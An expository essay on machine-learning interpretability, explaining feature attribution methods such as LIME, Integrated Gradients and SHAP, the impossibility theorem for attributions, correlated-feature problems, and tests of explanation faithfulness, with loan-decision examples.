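# Interpretability as a basis for reducing bias and trusting AI in science, and the limits of explanation methods

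## What it means to explain a model, and what explanations are asked to do

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Many researchers use "explainability" to mean the same thing. Banks, courts and hospitals now act on the outputs of models that nobody can follow step by step, and researchers have responded with hundreds of methods for producing explanations. They hope these explanations will help people find and remove unfair bias, know when to rely on a prediction, and gain scientific knowledge from accurate models.

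### A loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers, each containing features (such as debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts) and a label (whether the borrower repaid). In supervised learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs closely match the labels. The result is a trained model, a function h that takes a new applicant's features x and returns a prediction h(x), such as a 71 per cent probability of repayment. The bank then applies a decision rule. If the rule is to lend only when the probability is above 80 per cent, the bank turns this applicant down.

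When a bank uses a machine-learning model to assess applicants, nobody there has written down why an applicant should be refused. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that the creators of a traditional rule-based program determine its predictions themselves, whereas the creators of a machine-learning model specify only how it learns. The model learns correlations between features and labels, which can be odd. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier can score very well by labelling everything orange a basketball. Researchers call this kind of pattern a spurious correlation, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

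A loan officer can read some models directly. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has used logistic regression for its credit models and cited interpretability as a reason. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, so the weights are the whole rule. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of simple units. According to Beisbart and Räz, even scientists who know every parameter of such a network do not understand how it works, because the units interact in ways too complex to map onto features that people recognise.

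The network is a black-box model, one whose computation a person cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A proprietary model could be quite simple, but people cannot follow it because the company keeps its workings secret.

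A model is interpretable by design if its makers built it so that a person can read its actual decision rule. Rudin thinks there is no all-purpose test for this, because what counts as readable varies with the domain. Makers usually constrain the model's form, for example by allowing only a handful of features or by forcing the predicted risk to rise with the number of late payments. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such models where they are feasible, but note that large language models and many other modern systems have no known formulation of this kind. That may be changing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to build language models whose outputs people could trace to the pieces of input text that affected them, the concepts that contributed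 to them, and similar examples in the training data.

Other models can be given post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to describe the model's behaviour. Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the prediction, such as a debt ratio five points lower. Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. People also often treat a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as an explanation. Feature attribution is the most common choice in practice: 24 of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used it, with 16 different techniques among them. Rudin notes that an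 "explanation" in this sense concerns how a model works, not how the world works. She also finds the word misleading, because a model built to explain a black box is not always designed to mimic the black box's calculations.

An explanation can also be local, covering a single prediction (why did this applicant get 71 per cent?), or global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs. In a logistic regression, the weight on late payments is the same for every applicant, so one set of weights explains both a single prediction and the whole model. In a neural network, late payments might count heavily against a young applicant and hardly at all against an older one, so a correct explanation of the young applicant's refusal would be wrong for the older applicant's. Lipton's example of a local explanation is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect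 the output and may look very different if one pixel changes.

### Several properties under one name

Lipton's main contribution was to argue that models can't be ranked on a single scale of interpretability, because the word covers several properties that need not occur together. He first separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model whose workings stay hidden. Humans have only post-hoc interpretability, since their brains are black boxes but they can give accounts of their decisions. The process that produces the account may be distinct from the process that produced the decision.

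Transparency then divides again:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can for example prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

A logistic regression with five familiar features has all three properties. It stops being simulatable if it has thousands of features. If its features are heavily engineered, as linear models often need to match a neural network, it stops being decomposable, though its training remains just as well understood. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight that looks readable has to be interpreted carefully. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination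 may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The reasons for wanting interpretability are just as mixed. Lipton lists five: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. All five reflect a gap between what training optimises, usually accuracy on data like the training data, and what people want from the model once it is in use. Trust can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good record of accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may also mean a feeling of ease with the model, or a willingness to hand over control to it. That willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

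Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which property they mean and show that the model has it. The field has been slow to take this up. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77 per cent proposed a new method while 11 per cent contained any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. (A language model did the counting. It agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a small sample, so the figures are rough.)

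The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further than Lipton, arguing that people can state and pursue the goals behind interpretability without mentioning interpretability. Beisbart and Räz think she draws this conclusion too quickly, since understanding a model might be useful for many ends at once, as money is. Either way, it makes sense to ask whether explanations serve each goal separately.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

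An explanation can be good in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the bank trains a second program on loan officers' past letters and uses it to add a sentence to each refusal, such as "Your debt ratio is too high." The sentence is plausible, but it may have no connection with the computation behind the refusal, which might have depended on the applicant's postcode.

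Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. A less plausible explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers. Yet none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model reached its answer. So the fact that an explanation helps users does not show that it is faithful to the model.

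Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can nearly always find some input where it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or range of inputs.

### Bias and unfair bias

"Bias" also has both a neutral sense and a moral one. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses it for any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same model can be biased by one standard but not by another, and sometimes no model can satisfy both. For example, if the law forbids lenders to use a feature that helps predict repayment, a model must either deviate from the legal standard by using the feature or deviate from the statistical one by ignoring it.

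A trained model has a bias, in the descriptive sense, when some attribute of the input systematically shifts its decisions. For example, the bank's model gives lower probabilities to people with many late payments, which is a bias the bank wants. A bias is unfair when it is wrong by a stated moral or legal standard. The clearest cases involve a protected attribute, a trait such as race or gender on which the decision should not depend. Removing the protected attribute from the data does not guarantee that the bias is gone, because another feature may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the protected attribute.

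Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, shows that a proxy for ethnicity can look innocent. In the 2000 US census, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. When the boards ran short of teachers, children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where alphabetical order had grouped together about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. They took the exam under the same conditions as everyone else, so nobody was disadvantaged. The sorting rule and its correlation with ethnicity were much the same in both cases, but only the first was unfair, so a full description of the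 rule would not be enough to tell which case was unfair.

### Three arguments for explanations

Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* (2025) lists three goals: to improve a model, to justify it and its predictions, and to discover insights. Practitioners give similar answers. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8 per cent wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to enhance trust, and 52.9 per cent wanted to debug a model. These hopes rest on three arguments, which the people who make them seldom write out in full.

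The bias argument runs:

1. An explanation reports what the model uses to make its predictions.
2. A person can tell from this report whether the model has an unfair bias.
3. Developers can remove a bias that someone has found in this way.

Therefore explanations enable people to find and remove unfair bias.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims. Three of them closely match this argument. They hold that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources and mitigate it. People usually want explanations for this purpose because comparing outcomes, such as approval rates between groups, can reveal a gap without revealing the mechanism that produced it. At the bank, an attribution method might show that postcode lowers many scores. An auditor would recognise postcode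 as a proxy for race, and the engineers would retrain the model without it. For language models, mitigation can mean working on the model's internals. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys methods that first find the components through which gender bias passes, then either adjust their activity while the model runs or permanently change the model's parameters.

If the argument is sound, a bank could discover an unfair bias before refusing anyone, check how a single applicant was treated, and fix the cause of a disparity instead of adjusting the results afterwards.

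The reliance argument concerns individual predictions:

1. An explanation shows a person the model's reasons for a prediction, meaning the features and patterns that produced it.
2. The person can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. Predictions that rest on good reasons are mostly right, and predictions that rest on bad reasons are mostly wrong.

Therefore people who see a model's reasons will accept its right predictions and reject its wrong ones.

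*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) divides what researchers call appropriate reliance into two parts, relying on advice that helps and not relying on advice that does not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) tabulates the ways people fail to do this. They over-rely when they give up a correct initial answer for wrong advice, and under-rely when they keep a wrong initial answer despite correct advice.

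In Molnar's example of how an explanation might help, a model forecasts an unusually low water supply, which would oblige officials to issue drought plans. The officials look at why the model made this forecast and investigate before acting if the explanation conflicts with what hydrologists know. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for medicine, where a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

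If this argument is sound, a person and a model together could do better than either alone. The person would catch many of the model's errors while making each decision, before knowing the right answer.

The discovery argument is the shortest:

1. The model predicts a phenomenon reliably.
2. The explanation is faithful to the model.

Therefore what the model uses to make its predictions is how the phenomenon works.

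Reliability here means a demonstrated record of correct predictions on the kind of case at hand. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) reject the inference that an explanation of a reliable model describes how the phenomenon works. Let f be the true function that governs the phenomenon, h the trained model and g the explanation. The inference is that g describes f because g approximates h and h approximates f. By "how the phenomenon works" they mean its causes and mechanisms and what would happen if conditions changed, which is more than a pattern good enough for prediction.

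They find scientists explaining models in this spirit in fields including neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics and medicine. *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter in an older edition of Molnar's textbook, states the underlying idea that when scientists apply black-box models to large datasets, the model replaces the data as the source of knowledge, and interpretability is the way to extract that knowledge. In one of Molnar's examples, a 2019 study of almond orchards, researchers trained a model to predict yields and then extracted from it how fertiliser affected the predicted yield.

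If the discovery argument is sound, they had also learned how fertiliser affects almonds. By the same argument, economists could learn from the bank's model why people fail to repay their debts, provided the model had a good enough record and the explanation was faithful. Doctors could learn the mechanism of a disease from an accurate model of it, without an experiment.

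## What a feature attribution score says

The bias argument and the reliance argument both assume that an explanation shows what a model used to make a prediction. For a feature attribution, whether this is true depends on what the scores measure. LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all compare a prediction with the model's outputs on other inputs. Each method uses different inputs for the comparison, so a score from one doesn't mean the same thing as a score from another.

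### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME around the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a linear one close to a single input. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, LIME follows these steps:

1. Describe the message by which words are present.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some words deleted at random.
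3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to these outputs, using no more than a set number of words.

The scores are the weights in the linear model. A large positive weight means that deleting the word tended to lower the output. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

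Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test posts. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a spurious correlation that its accuracy did not reveal, and the developers could confirm this by counting words in the data.

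They also described two limits of LIME. No set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". And if the model is far from linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although users can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

### Integrated Gradients

An obvious attribution score for a feature in a neural network is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. However, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though only that input could have raised the output.

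Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline b, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂h/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline to the input, which is 2, gives a score of 1. For reasonably smooth models, the scores of all the features add up to h(x) − h(b). Each score is one feature's share of the difference in output between this input and the baseline, so a different baseline gives different scores.

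### SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way for a team to divide its winnings when its members have contributed unequally. His method credits each player with the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

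Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. With d features, the SHAP score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The right-hand bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before feature i.

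Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is settled, no other scores of this additive kind have all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same amount, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

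They also found that LIME produces SHAP scores if one replaces its weighting of the altered copies with a particular formula. LIME's own weighting is a rule of thumb, and the resulting scores can violate local accuracy or consistency.

A proof of uniqueness shows only that a single method meets a chosen set of requirements, and other reasonable requirements lead to other scores. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path from the baseline. Shapley's method gives each input 0.5, because neither raises the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their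 claims that Integrated Gradients is unique, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four new proofs, each from a different set of axioms.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a high income and long employment, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a high income and half have long employment, independently of each other. The model therefore approves one applicant in four, so its average output is 0.25. The attribution calculation for an applicant with neither starts from four averages.

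| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average output, v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Income (low) | 0 |
| Employment (short) | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

If income joins first, the average output falls from 0.25 to 0. If it joins second, the average is already 0 and stays there. The SHAP score for income is the mean of these two changes, −0.25 and 0, or −0.125. Employment gets −0.125 for the same reason. The two scores add up to −0.25, which is the applicant's output minus the average output.

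A higher income alone would leave the output at 0, and so would longer employment alone, though the applicant might naturally conclude that a higher income would help.

A second model adds 0.25 for a high income and 0.25 for long employment. Its average output is also 0.25, the same applicant also gets 0, and the SHAP scores are again −0.125 each. Under this model, though, a higher income would raise the applicant's output to 0.25. Because the applicant's scores are identical under both models, they can't show whether a higher income would change the output.

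The scores correctly divide the gap between this applicant and the average one. They can mislead other applicants in other ways. Under the first model, someone with a high income and short employment gets +0.125 for income and −0.375 for employment, but losing the high income would change nothing, because the model already refuses this person.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that all methods with two particular properties have this problem.

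A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline distribution: Σ φᵢ = h(x) − E[h(X)]. The baseline distribution may be the training data, as in SHAP, or a single input, as in Integrated Gradients.

Suppose a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, h(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d). An attribution method is linear if, for every such model, it gives feature i the same score it would give if hᵢ were the entire model.

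SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. LIME and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting a score as a hypothesis test. For example, a user might want to know whether a model's output rises or falls as income increases slightly from an applicant's present level. The user sees only the scores and applies a rule, possibly a randomized one, to reach a verdict of "rising" or "falling". The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a "rising" verdict across all models whose output rises. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "falling" verdict across all models whose output falls.

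The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and that some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines further out. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this second condition.

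Under these assumptions, every rule based on complete and linear scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and answers "falling" 70 per cent of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. A rule that labels every falling model "falling" at least 90 per cent of the time also labels at least one rising model "falling" at least 90 per cent of the time. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a feature and not responding to it.

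The proof uses a model that depends only on income and can behave in any way near the applicant's income. Further out, the model follows a straight line whose slope can be chosen freely. By completeness, income's score is hᵢ(xᵢ) − E[hᵢ(Xᵢ)], the output at the applicant's income minus the average output. Changing the slope changes the average but leaves the model unchanged near the applicant, so the slope can be set to make the score equal any chosen number. A model that rises near the applicant's income and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, and any rule based on the score must give both the same verdict. Linearity extends the construction to models that add up the effects of several features.

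### How far the theorem reaches

This is a worst-case result. It shows that every way of reading the scores fails for some models, but not that the scores are useless for the models banks actually train. A user may also know more about the model than the theorem assumes. If the bank guarantees that its model's output never falls as income rises, the user doesn't need to test whether a higher income would lower it.

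The proof does not apply to linear models, because they are not a rich enough class for its construction. The SHAP score in a linear model with independent features is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Anyone who knows that the model is linear and how far the applicant is from the average can divide the score by that distance to recover the weight. The proof also covers only the most common version of SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that conditions on known features.

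They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets to see whether ordinary training avoids the worst case. Five datasets were tables, including one on credit approval, and three were collections of images. They used the scores to answer whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds much to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and running the network each time.

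SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results may be less informative, since each feature was a single pixel and few people would try to interpret one pixel's score.

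The experiment on raising and lowering features treated a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would help. A defender of SHAP could object that this is a misreading, because SHAP's definition never supported it. Even in a linear model with a positive weight on income, a person with a below-average income gets a negative score, though a higher income would help. The objection seems right about the definition, but people do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure.

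Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then answer it by running the model on changed inputs. In the loan example, three further runs (high income only, long employment only, and both) would show the refused applicant which of these changes, if any, would reverse the decision. For models whose output can't change faster than a known rate, they proved that enough random queries will detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, with no false alarms and as small a chance of a miss as the user likes. But checking whether a 5 per cent change in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs for a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The bank can do this more easily than the applicant, who usually has no way to run the model.

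Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, trace the difficulty to the complexity of the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of prediction that the output alone does not. SHAP scores are informative if the model is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not if the tree could be of any depth. Gradients are informative for differentiable functions whose slope and curvature stay small, but not for differentiable functions in general. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is simple. This is a problem for post-hoc explanation because people most want explanations of complicated models.

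### Correlated features

Income and employment were independent in the loan example, but in real data most features are related to some others. The definition of v(S) is then ambiguous, because "the remaining features vary as they do in the data" can mean two things.

Interventional SHAP draws values for the remaining features from all applicants, while conditional SHAP draws them only from applicants who share this applicant's values for the features in S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but their approximations assumed independent features and so in effect computed the interventional version.

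Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was better than the definition. In their example, two features are always equal, and both are 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional answer correct because the goal is to measure how each input affects the program's output, and the second input has no effect.

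This affects whether an explanation can show which features a model uses. A non-zero interventional SHAP score, if computed exactly, proves that the model depends on the feature for at least some inputs, but a score of zero for one applicant does not prove that the model ignores it. Even a large conditional SHAP score does not prove that the model uses the feature.

Interventional SHAP mixes values from different people, so it runs the model on combinations that could never occur, such as a small loan with an enormous monthly repayment, and nobody has checked how the model behaves on them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a trade-off between this problem and the extra work of modelling how all the features depend on one another, which conditional SHAP requires. A third version, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), also counts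 the indirect effects that one feature has through others, but users must know which features cause which.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), a group that included both inventors of SHAP, gave the most direct reply to these criticisms in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on what the user wants to know, and they tested this on two problems.

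For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and assumed that applicants wanted to lower their predicted risk. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP scores, then set the top features in each ranking, in turn, to their average values. Predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because conditional SHAP gave high scores to features that the model hardly used. For the second, they looked for the genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug, using real gene data and a simulated response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had used one gene from each group of correlated genes, selected more or less arbitrarily, and conditional SHAP distributed the score across the group.

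These results support the claim that the choice of version should depend on the question. But both experiments used linear or logistic models, which are the easiest case for any attribution method. Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional SHAP could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its makers left out. In their example, conditional SHAP attributed part of a mortality model's predictions to body mass index, even though body mass index was not one of the model's inputs.

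Even modest correlation between features can make attribution methods rank their importance wrongly. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog (their own views, not the Bank's), reports a simulation with 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights, repeating this 500 times. With independent features, the rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly (a rank correlation near 1). With correlated features, the rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, although the median correlation between features was only about 0.2. In many runs, one of the three most important features was ranked outside the top ten.

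They conclude that attribution methods can obscure what drives a model. The simulation doesn't quite show this, because it compares the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with how the fitted models behave. When two features are correlated, a model can predict well while relying on the wrong one, and a faithful explanation of that model would disagree with the true weights. The result is better evidence against using attributions to learn about the world, as the discovery argument proposes, than against using them to learn about a model.

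Switching to another version of SHAP does not always help with unstable rankings. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two correlated features have equal effects, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other higher. In simulations of this case, the order flipped close to half the time under both the standard and interventional settings of the SHAP software. The ranking can become stable if one feature has a sufficiently larger effect.

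### Fixing the question

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a statistic such as a mean or a p-value. Each reduces something complicated to a few numbers, and is useful only if people know which question the numbers answer. A counterfactual explanation meets this condition because it shows what would have to change for the decision to be different. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions mostly don't meet it. They are supposed to show which features are "important", but different methods give such different answers that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

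Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a more favourable view of the same facts in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every attribution method depends on choices such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. When two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes little sense because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices alongside the scores, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

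On this view, SHAP is good for a narrow task, which is dividing the difference between one output and the average output among the features. Refused applicants usually want to know something else, but sometimes this division is what people want. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where the number itself matters and it is useful for the parts to add up to the whole.

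Stating the question may not be enough if the reader can't tell whether the scores answer it for the model at hand. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age. A plot of many patients shows this score rising with age, so the doctor would probably infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That inference is safe if the model is additive, meaning that it sums separate effects of each feature, because the score for age then depends on age alone. In a model with interactions, changing a patient's age can also change the scores for other features, such as chest pain during exercise. The paper shows a case where the age scores rise with age across patients,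 but this patient's predicted risk falls if only age is increased.

They propose that whoever provides the explanation should attach a card listing which conclusions are valid. For SHAP, the card shows the scores of the 50 most similar patients and how much the prediction changes when the provider varies each patient's age and runs the model again. If the range of these changes is narrow and follows the plot, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one. If the range is wide, the card includes a warning against reading the plot this way. The extra runs are the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and the doctor learns more from them than from the SHAP scores about how the model responds to age.

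## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

The explanation cards test one conclusion at a time. Testing whether a whole method is faithful is harder, because researchers usually don't know which features a model uses and so have nothing to compare the explanations with. They can build artificial models whose workings they know, but they typically lack this knowledge for the black-box models in real use, as Krishna, Han and colleagues observe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

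### Deleting the important features

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant, and an attribution method gives its highest scores to late payments and debt ratio. If these two features drove the prediction, replacing them with average values should change the output more than replacing two other features would. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their LendingClub model.

However, deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a dog's head in a photograph is replaced with a grey hole, a classifier's output might change because the hole is strange, whether or not the head mattered. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with Remove and Retrain, a test that deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. But this tests the new model rather than the one that needed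 explaining. If the average age of an applicant's accounts carries much the same information as late payments, the new model can use it instead and lose no accuracy, even though the old model relied on late payments. Krishna and colleagues add that people often want explanations of models they can't retrain because they have no access to them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness check different things. A method can pass one and fail another, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions about it.

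### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a less demanding test, meant only to catch methods that ignore the model. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, until nothing the network had learned was left. After each step they recomputed the saliency map for the same picture. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change a lot when that learning is gone.

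Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which marks broad regions of a picture, changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. This method is a variant of the gradient that produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

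In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores no longer bore any relation to the original ones. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this change. Methods that failed these tests had nonetheless scored well on other measures, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

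The strength of this evidence depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so the two maps may look alike even if the method works. They designed tasks where the correct map was known in advance and a random network would not produce it. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

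This is a good reply to the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less reassuring for someone debugging an ordinary single-object classifier, who might still see much the same map from a trained network and a scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that doesn't depend on the model, but they worry that, on well-chosen tasks, the test is too easy to pass to help people choose between methods.

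### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always did this and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all expected the numbers to differ, since LIME and SHAP scores mean different things. They were bothered when the methods named different top features or gave the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

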